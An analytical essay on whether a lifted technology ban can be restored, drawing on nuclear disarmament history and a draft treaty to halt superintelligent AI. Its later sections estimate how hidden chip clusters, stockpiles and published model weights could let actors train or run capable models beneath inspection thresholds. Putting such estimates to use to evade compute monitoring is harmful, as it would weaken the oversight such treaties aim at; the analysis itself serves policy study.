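# Lifting a technology ban that may be impossible to restore

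## What lifting a ban releases, and why the order of steps matters

A technology ban is an enforced prohibition on developing, holding or using a technology. States have agreed to ban chemical and biological weapons, and some researchers now propose banning the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI). A government that keeps a ban in force can still lift it later, but once it does, it may be unable to restore it. While the technology is legal, people build equipment for it, copy its files, publish its methods, learn the skills it requires and come to depend on it, and a new law does not by itself reverse any of these changes.

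A *relaxation* is any step that permits something a ban had forbidden, from a single licence up to full repeal. A *re-ban* is a ban that a government reimposes after a relaxation. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology's equipment, files, knowledge and skills to new holders. *Recall* means ending the access that a relaxation gave, in practice as well as in law.

A government can reinstate a ban and still fail to recall the technology released while the ban was lifted. Suppose it lets a company publish the weights of an AI model, the file of numbers that makes up the trained system, and withdraws the permission a year later. The company takes the file down, but everyone who downloaded it in the meantime can still run and alter their copies.

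Bans can also become hard to reverse, which limits the asymmetry. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that some actors may spend resources on preserving an agreement even after safe development has become possible, and the benefits lost in those years cannot be recovered. A political decision is still enough to end an entrenched ban, but it cannot retrieve a file that strangers have copied.

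### Degrees of irreversibility

Recall can also partly succeed. Specialists in nuclear disarmament have studied reversibility with the opposite aim, because they want it to be difficult for a state that gives up its weapons to rearm. In 2011 three researchers at VERTIC, a British organisation that works on treaty verification, proposed defining irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal". A background paper for a conference at Wilton Park (2023), a British venue for diplomatic meetings, adopted their definition, partly because political priorities can change fast and a state may come to regret an earlier commitment.

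The VERTIC study treats irreversibility as a scale, whose two ends Ritchie (2023) describes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. At the lower end, a state has dismantled its nuclear explosives but kept everything else, including warhead components. At the upper end, it has given up both the weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie would extend the scale to cover civil reactors and fuel plants, because a state that keeps them can rearm more easily. Even then, a state willing to spend whatever time and money it takes can probably make the weapons again. Ritchie therefore distinguishes "adequate" irreversibility, which policy can increase, from "total" irreversibility, which no process can guarantee.

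*Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, published on the website New Paradigms Forum, calls irreversibility in the strong sense a fiction. People can rebuild what they have built before, and more easily, because everyone now knows that it works and many know roughly how. The argument is about disarmament, but it applies equally to reimposing a ban, because people would still know the technology is possible after a government had collected the machines.

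An assessment of a lifted ban should measure how long restoring the ban would take, how much it would cost, and how far inspectors would have to intrude into places they had left alone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies a rough scale of this kind to AI, listing fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain it. Barnett grades four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspection. Six are graded as difficult to reverse, such as the scattering of AI chips to untracked places, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including better training algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. The grades are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but they show that a single relaxation can set off some changes that are much harder to reverse than others.

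The scale should include intrusion because a re-ban may remain possible but become much harsher than the original ban. By Barnett's figures, training a leading AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes a single cluster of only a few chips. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, a government can monitor a modest number of very large data centres, but afterwards it has to monitor every small cluster able to run the model. If it cannot trust that monitoring, the last resort Barnett describes is to switch the chips off, which also stops their harmless uses.

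Proving that a step has been taken is a separate problem from making it hard to reverse. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, examined nine steps towards disarmament and estimated how hard each would be to reverse and to verify. AI clearly shows why the two should be assessed separately. A developer could delete every copy of a model and still be unable to convince a rival state of it, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

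Barnett thinks nobody knows in advance when restoring a ban would go from difficult to impossible, because no one can say how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments may not realize they have passed that point until afterward.

### What carries a technology

How fully a relaxed ban can be restored depends on what has spread. Equipment, such as centrifuges, laboratories and AI chips, is the most visible. Files such as weapon designs and model weights can also spread, as can published methods that let a competent stranger repeat the work. Skilled people take what they know to their next employer, and users arrange their businesses or lives around the technology.

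Ritchie reaches a similar list from the sociology of technology, where scholars describe a working technology as a web of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. On this view, a nuclear weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, training recruits, writing manuals and refurbishing warheads. If that effort declines, the complex deteriorates and becomes harder to rebuild over time, which would favour a government that wants to end the programme. A file of model weights needs no such upkeep. A copy stored on a disk will work as well in five years as it does today, provided someone has the hardware to run it.

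Dependent users also make a ban harder to restore by weakening a government's will to do so. Ritchie distinguishes a state's capacity to reverse a decision from its intent to reverse it, and users mainly affect intent. Barnett expects that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become the most prominent ones, and people will have invested heavily on the assumption that progress will continue. A government might then still be able to find the chips and close the laboratories, but lack the votes to do it.

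### A draft treaty to halt advanced AI

The problem is most concrete in proposals to halt AI development, because most of their proponents intend the halt to end one day. The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Barnett is one of the four co-authors, so the same group wrote the treaty and graded what could undermine it. The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it.

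Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so Scher and colleagues limit computation instead. They count it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and measure hardware in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs prior approval and monitoring |
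| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips outside monitored sites | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Prohibited |

The upper limit is slightly below the training compute of strong models from August 2025; Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and under optimistic assumptions they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small private cluster could therefore reach the lower limit easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. States would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues present all these numbers as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

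Limits on computation alone would not be enough, because better algorithms can produce more capable AI with the same number of operations. The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper, on ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, though they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

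Much would stay legal under the treaty, which takes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as its starting point. On the book's website, under the heading *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars and would exempt medical AI under oversight. They add that better verification would allow more activities to continue.

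The draft already gives up on recalling some existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had public weights. Scher and colleagues concede that states could not feasibly stop people from using those models, so the draft forbids only large modifications to them. This is why older models have a separate limit.

### Relaxing the treaty one step at a time

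Finke, who examines how such an agreement could end, models a relaxation as an increase in permitted training computation, with gradual increases leading towards full termination. If the parties raised the limit tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, and changed their minds two years later, the chips would still be in monitored facilities, and inspectors could enforce the old limit again. But developers would still have the models they had trained and the methods they had discovered in the meantime. If a company had published weights, the cap on private clusters might not help. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around 1,000 gigabytes, so a model of that size could fit, though only just.

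The legal half of the reversal could also fail. Scher and colleagues give each member of the governing council, at first the United States and China, a veto over changes to the limits. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body may change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. So either country could keep the higher limit in place, and then nobody would attempt a recall.

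The order of steps matters because it determines how much control a government keeps if it decides to stop. It can first let a developer train a larger model under guard, then let the public use it on the developer's own computers, and only then consider publishing the weights. In that order, it can stop after any step before publication with most of its control intact. If it publishes first, it has already made the other decisions too. Monitoring is also far more useful if it is in place before the limit rises. Caution about the final release may still come too late. Barnett places the decisive moment at training, at least for models that are dangerous in themselves or could speed up the building of dangerous ones, because nobody can verify that a trained model has been deleted.

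### Why a ban needs an exit

Never relaxing the ban would avoid the risk of an irreversible mistake. The treaty has no end date, but its drafters intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they doubt that it can last that long. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that "some other off-ramp will be needed". They reason that research probably cannot be stopped completely, so someone would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or a rogue actor would get around the ban. They also do not want a permanent halt, which they guess would require draconian control over what people think and do. They would prefer to use the time to develop biotechnology that makes future researchers far more intelligent, and to let those researchers attempt the transition.

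A reader can accept the premise without sharing that plan, which is itself speculative. The premise comes from people who want the ban, so it is an admission against interest. It also changes the comparison a decision-maker faces, because if a ban leaks, capability spreads without anyone having chosen when or under what conditions, and keeping the ban means accepting that spread. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the danger of a secret project under the treaty against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. That would be a bad time to start thinking about how to end a ban, yet Finke finds that the subject has received little attention and that none of eight comparable sets of treaties, on arms and on the environment, names criteria for its own complete termination.

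In a more distant scenario, an AI system would enforce the ban. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers systems that refuse to help build any successor lacking the same guarantees, and warns that this could lock in badly chosen rules as firmly as good ones. In that case, imposing the ban might be the irreversible step.

For the nearer cases, a decision-maker needs to find out whether a ban can be relaxed in a way that keeps recall possible and, if not, how much more evidence of safety the irreversible step should require. Both questions depend on the *recall probability*, the chance that a recall, once ordered, removes the remaining danger. Relaxing the ban is a trial that a government can end if this probability is close to one, but a permanent decision if it is close to zero, even if the law provides for review.

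## Listing what would spread and what could be taken back

The chance of taking a technology back depends on what would spread while the ban is relaxed, so anyone judging a proposal to relax it should start by listing these things. For each carrier of the technology, from equipment to dependent users, they need to know how people copy it, who would hold it after a few years of legal use, whether inspectors could find those holders, and whether it decays when unused. Decay would help a later ban work even where inspectors could not find the holders.

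Some of what spreads after a ban is lifted is dangerous on its own, while some is useless without something a government still controls. The general design of a fission bomb has been public since 1945, but building one also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and which states guard. A new ban can still work after a design has spread, as long as states keep control of the material needed to use it.

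### The argument that weapons can be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute an assumption that most writers on nuclear weapons take for granted, that the weapons cannot be uninvented. They start from the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, diagrams or computer files, and tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and perhaps cannot. The standard example of tacit knowledge is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

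Explicit knowledge that many people have stored will survive almost anything short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, and it fades if people stop practising and train no successors. If all design of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, the documents would still exist, but the people able to fill the gaps in them would be dead. A state that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier than inventing it the first time. They say the weapons would be "uninvented" only in a qualified sense, and they leave open whether such a halt is likely or desirable.

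MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reprinted the study almost unchanged. The study's history begins at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. By 1943 physicists understood most of the relevant nuclear physics, and several of them expected the design to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought anyone with enough plutonium could easily put a bomb together. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

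Most of the unexpected work was engineering. No existing gun was both fast enough to fire two pieces of uranium together and light enough for a bomb that an aircraft could carry. Plutonium from reactors turned out to emit too many stray neutrons for a gun design, so the laboratory had to use implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. This required work in fields the physicists knew less well, and even moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles became a major problem.

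MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they regarded a prediction as pretty good if the measured force of the explosion was within 25 per cent of the predicted force. They used their judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and failed. Estimates of the number of experienced American designers ranged from about fifty to seventy.

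Some of this testimony came from people who opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a motive to stress the skills that tests maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of such skills.

### How long later programmes took

If explicit knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first, at least where they had plans to copy. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, and the intervals are calculated from those dates.

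| Country | Start | First bomb | Years taken | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | Detailed diagram and description from a spy |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 | None known |
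| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | 3 | Little, including shredded but legible Soviet notes |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Not applicable | Uncertain |

The Soviet and British cases are the most informative, because both teams set out to copy the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, had supplied a description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The British had Fuchs himself and more than twenty others who had been at Los Alamos. They still knew little about working plutonium, changed the design twice, and solved some problems only in the last months before the test.

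Later cases fit the pattern, though they are harder to check. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a tested warhead design, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and relevant software from Western companies, and had plenty of computing power. Its programme began in the mid-1970s and had still not produced a weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 explains part of the delay, but a shortage of skilled people also held back uranium enrichment and weapon design.

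MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that these intervals do not show how long it takes to design a bomb. Every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, and some governments were in more of a hurry than others. Tacit skill also seems to matter less for the second step, from atomic to hydrogen bombs, since three of the four countries that took it after the United States did so faster.

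The first test by each later nuclear state also seems to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to acquire. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the documents from Los Alamos, but its first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. In *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis treats this as an excellent example of how little documents help without experience. I think it is weaker evidence than that, because Livermore had deliberately tried a new core material instead of copying a design that worked.

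The record also doesn't show how difficult it would be to build a crude weapon, because the well-documented programmes treated their first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could build something workable. He later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to the skills such a group would lack. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew of nobody who had tried, but could not rule it out.

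Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim of uninvention. The delay would still help a government restoring a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that with open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other states might detect an attempt at reinvention before it succeeded.

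### Fogbank

The United States later lost a weapons skill by accident and had to recover it. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed new Fogbank to refurbish the W76. It had closed the old plant, and many of the people who had developed the process had retired.

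The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published the official audit, *Nuclear Weapons*, in 2009. GAO found that NNSA had recognised early on that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make the material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes GAO's further explanation that NNSA had kept few records of the process. NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year later than planned.

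Better records would not have preserved all the missing knowledge, because the original makers never had some of it. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, traced the trouble to an impurity in the original raw material. The modern process removed it, and the original makers had not known that it mattered.

Lost skill caused only part of the delay. GAO also blamed NNSA's management: the new plant opened about a year late, staff did not use an existing pilot plant as planned, and work on a substitute material started too late. NNSA says, in an account reproduced on the Center's page, that the problems are over and the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than, the original product". Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, concludes in *Curating the Stockpile*, its comment on the Los Alamos article, that restoring production had only needed some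 emphasis. The group adds that others had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, so both sides had reasons to exaggerate.

Fogbank supports the claim that organisations forget, but it also shows that a rich state can recover a lost process at moderate cost. NNSA had working laboratories, a large budget and existing warheads to examine. A state without these might take far longer, so an inventory should estimate the decay of know-how separately for each likely holder.

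### What keeps a skill alive

Forgetting how to make a technology helps restore a ban only if the neglect is long and fairly complete. Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but its parts remain in place, and strong decline, in which the materials, skills and institutions are so far dismantled that reassembling them is very hard. The United States entered a weak decline in nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest in the weapons, fewer officers built careers around them, and the laboratories lost experienced designers after testing ended. Critics called this "structural disarmament", and the government then acted to reverse it. A government, or any other holder that wants to keep the ability, can therefore halt such a decline if it notices in time.

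Legal work in related fields also preserves skills. Reactor engineers learn to handle fissile material and calculate how neutrons behave in it, and specialists in mining and anti-tank weapons learn to shape explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that foreign help with nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent without directly aiding its weapons programme. According to Dennis, India and Israel seem to have applied some knowledge from their civil programmes to weapons.

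Political scientists disagree about whether civil nuclear technology helps spread weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to obtain the bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire weapons if they received "sensitive" help, such as assistance with weapon design or with plants that produce fissile material. But in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He argues that such programmes add technical ability but also attract scrutiny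 and make sanctions more damaging.

A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil help, so the correlations Fuhrmann and Kroenig report may overstate how much the help contributed. The distinction between general and sensitive help is still useful for an inventory. Training a thousand reactor operators and handing over an enrichment plant both transfer nuclear technology, but the plant lets its owner make the scarcest ingredient of a weapon.

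Machines can also take over a skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Software and equipment that early weapons programmes had to develop themselves have also come on the market. A skill that is scarce when a government relaxes a ban may therefore be replaced by commercial products by the time the government wants to restore the ban.

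### Why model weights differ from a bomb design

An engineer with a warhead drawing must still acquire the materials and skills to build the warhead, whereas a file of model weights is the finished product. The weights already incorporate the results of its developers' difficult judgements about which data to use, which settings to change and which failing runs to abandon.

Copies of a model's file are exact, so the thousandth performs just as the first did, and a simple calculation can confirm that two copies match. Weapons makers had nothing comparable. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had to judge whether two warheads built to the same design were really the same, because materials, suppliers and workers changed from one batch to the next.

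Running a model also takes much less skill than making one. Someone with the file needs suitable chips, software that is freely available for most published models, and ordinary server-management skills. Serving millions of customers cheaply from a very large model is a specialised job, but a group using a model for its own purposes does not have to do that. The file is a working model that can be copied, so the nuclear equivalent would be a spy bringing home a working bomb and a machine for duplicating it.

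The uninvention argument still applies to making new models. Training a frontier model takes know-how that companies do not publish and may not have written down. If a ban dispersed their teams for a generation, any successors would have to relearn much of it. Stored models could weaken this effect, because people who had never trained a model could learn part of the know-how from one that writes code and answers technical questions. How much they could learn would depend on the model, and there is no precedent in the nuclear record.

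### Proof that something is possible

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that even a long halt would not erase the knowledge that nuclear weapons work, and treat this as a limit on their thesis.

Knowing that a bomb could be built had a large effect on what governments spent. Before 1945 the Soviet government was not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima it moved from a modest research effort to an all-out programme, partly because it now felt threatened. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could manage such a project, and in 1954 France committed itself to one. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might not need an advanced industrial economy to build a bomb.

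Knowing which route worked also saves money. The United States pursued uranium and plutonium in parallel because either might fail. An official American history published in 1945 disclosed that both had succeeded, which helped the Soviet programme concentrate on plutonium first. Conversely, doubts about whether early hydrogen bomb designs could work at all had slowed the American programme.

Even a very cautious relaxation may release this kind of information. If a government allows one company to train a larger model inside a guarded facility, and the public learns what the model can do and roughly how much computation it took, every rival will know that a similar investment could succeed. The government could keep the result secret, but then outsiders could not check the evidence behind its next decision.

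### An inventory for a frontier AI model

Suppose a government lets one company train a model well above the limit in the MIRI draft treaty and sell access to it for two years, and then orders a recall. The entries below are judgements, which a real inventory would replace where possible with counts, such as the number of chips sold or staff with access to the weights.

| Carrier | How it spreads | Likely holders after two years | Can inspectors find them? | Does it decay if unused? |
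|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights kept by the developer | Exact digital copying | The developer and its data centres | Mostly, unless someone has stolen a copy | No |
| Weights published for download | Exact digital copying | Anyone | No | No |
| Training methods | Papers, code and staff who change jobs | Rival companies and universities | Only for methods still kept secret | Not once written down |
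| AI chips | Manufacture, resale and smuggling | Cloud companies, laboratories and private owners | Large clusters yes, small ones often not | Yes, as parts fail over the years |
| Engineers | Training on the job | The developer, its rivals and new firms | Mostly, through employers | Yes, over years, unless legal work keeps them in practice |
| Published outputs | Ordinary copying | Customers and the public | No | No |
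| Dependent businesses | New products and contracts | Companies, public agencies and their users | Yes | Yes, if they switch to something else |
| Proof of possibility | News | Everyone | Nothing to find | No |

To train a new model of this kind, a group would need methods, engineers and a large number of chips. If the government still controls the large clusters, it can block retraining even though the methods are public and the engineers remember them. Chips therefore play the role that fissile material plays in nuclear control. This control does not extend to published weights, because a cluster small enough to go unnoticed may be able to run them. The two rows for weights are therefore the most important in the table, and readers cannot assess a proposal unless it specifies which of the two applies.

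Engineers are easier to find than files, and the draft treaty already provides for tracking them. But they can't be made to forget what they know, and some would stay in practice because the treaty leaves small training runs unrestricted. Those runs would preserve some of their skills, as nuclear power preserves some of the skills needed to make bombs. A stricter rule would let more of these skills decay, but it would also end much harmless research.

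Most published outputs don't need to be recalled. The exceptions are outputs that are dangerous on their own, such as a working method for making a pathogen or an attack on widely used software, and outputs that rivals could use to train a copy of the model. Since nobody can retrieve an output once it has left the developer's computers, the inventory should cover what the model could be made to produce as well as what the developer expects customers to request.

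Businesses that depend on the model would be the easiest holders to find, and the government could cut off their access within hours if the model had stayed on the developer's machines. It would be less willing to do so if many hospitals, banks and public agencies had already dismissed the staff or dropped the software that the model replaced. An inventory should record which users have kept a working alternative, because their number will fall during the two years even if nothing else in the inventory changes.

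## Estimating how long a new ban would stay enforceable

A new ban will probably fail if the government's *reaction time* is longer than the technology's *diffusion time*. The reaction time is how long the government takes to notice harm, decide to restore the ban and carry out that decision. The diffusion time is how long it takes until someone beyond the ban's reach has the same capability.

For AI, the diffusion time depends on how the capability spreads. It is close to zero if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. If the weights stay secure, a company in a country outside the ban may train an equally capable model and publish it. If the ban binds every large developer, the main remaining danger is secret training, which becomes practical once training needs so little computation that inspectors would miss it.

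Nobody has measured the reaction time for an AI ban, but some stages are clearly faster than others. Testing can be quick. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers a model released the month before. But tests show what a model can do, and a government may wait for actual harm before it reverses a decision it has defended in public. Enforcement also takes time. The MIRI draft treaty allows 120 days to bring chips under monitoring, though a government that kept monitoring during the relaxation would have much less to do.

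### How soon open models catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones using one score that combines results from many benchmarks. From January to May 2026 the average lag was four months. For each day in that period, the group took the best open model available and found the latest date when it could plausibly have matched the best closed one. The test was lenient, since the open model had to beat the closed one in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months. The group's earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

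A newer measurement on a different index puts open models about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when the Kimi weights came out in November. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so a single measurement depends heavily on its date. Other major open releases since 2024 were between 71 and 175 days behind at launch.

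A government considering a recall would care more about dangerous abilities than about an average score, and the best data on dangerous abilities are about hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and ran longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did little to get the best performance from the open models.

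AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made in April 2026. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was released only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the conclusion. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and gives only a slightly longer lag for the same open model. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, puts the lag on hacking tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers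 find*.

These figures agree fairly well, but they may understate how far behind open models are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. And even when the lag is only a few months, the difference on the hardest tasks can be large. The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the open model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

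The lags also come from a period without a ban, when trailing companies could rent advanced chips and practise *distillation* (training a model on another model's outputs). The November 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. This is a journalist's estimate with no stated method, but it is reasonable to expect policy to affect the lag. The number of countries in the ban would affect it most. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

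### When secret training becomes possible

Suppose the ban binds every large developer and the weights stay secure. Anyone else who wants the capability must then train a model in secret, which gets easier every year as training methods improve.

Let C be the number of operations the capability needs today, M the largest training run that inspectors would miss, and g the factor by which the need falls each year. After t years the need is C divided by g to the power t. Secret training becomes possible when this equals M, which gives

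t = ln(C/M) / ln(g).

The draft treaty suggests an M of about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the 16 H100s it leaves unmonitored roughly two years. Researchers have estimated g at about 3, about 6, and between 16 and 60. The table gives the years of cover for a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly fall in the need (g) | Inspectors catch runs above 10²² | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
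| 3 times | 8.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 5.1 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 2.2 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

Epoch AI's data on individual models allow a rough check on g and show why the estimates differ so much. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored higher. The compute used therefore fell sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8 times a year, and it would have fallen further for an equal score. But another pair of models gives an absurd rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and three months later a new version of DeepSeek-R1 reached practically the same score with 4 × 10²⁴. Over a full year, that pace would cut the compute needed by a factor of almost 4,000.

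The likely explanation is that some companies train with much less compute than others at any given time, so a comparison of two models reflects differences between companies as well as progress over time. A study of scientific progress should remove the differences between companies, but for someone planning a recall they are partly a real danger, because the first company to reach a capability seldom uses the most efficient known method, and a secret project would copy that method. The compute needed may therefore fall steeply in the first months after a capability appears, so a planner should take the high estimates seriously even if they overstate long-run progress.

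### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that anyone outside the ban has to train a model from scratch, which is unnecessary once weights are published. Running costs are no barrier either. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison. The cap on private chips offers little lasting protection. According to Epoch AI's summary of its research in *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier systems within a year.

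Even an older published model shortens the time a new ban would stay enforceable, because a secret project could start from it and do only the additional training. The project could break the draft treaty's limit on such training by using a small hidden cluster. A finished model can also do more when users let it work longer. In the Lyptus tests that The Decoder describes, one model could handle hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers let it process five times as much text, it could handle tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. A model trained below the limit might therefore do dangerous work if its user spent enough on running it.

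Stockpiled chips raise M. While a ban is relaxed, anyone can buy chips legally, and some buyers may hide theirs when the ban returns. A group with 160 hidden H100s, worth about $5 million at 2025 prices, could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in two years, which halves the cover in the table's middle column.

The formula gives the date when a secret run first becomes small enough to hide, but it omits the time the run takes. That extra time favours the government. With 16 H100s, a group that timed its start to finish as early as possible would finish about nine months after the formula's date if g is 60, and about twenty months after it if g is 3.

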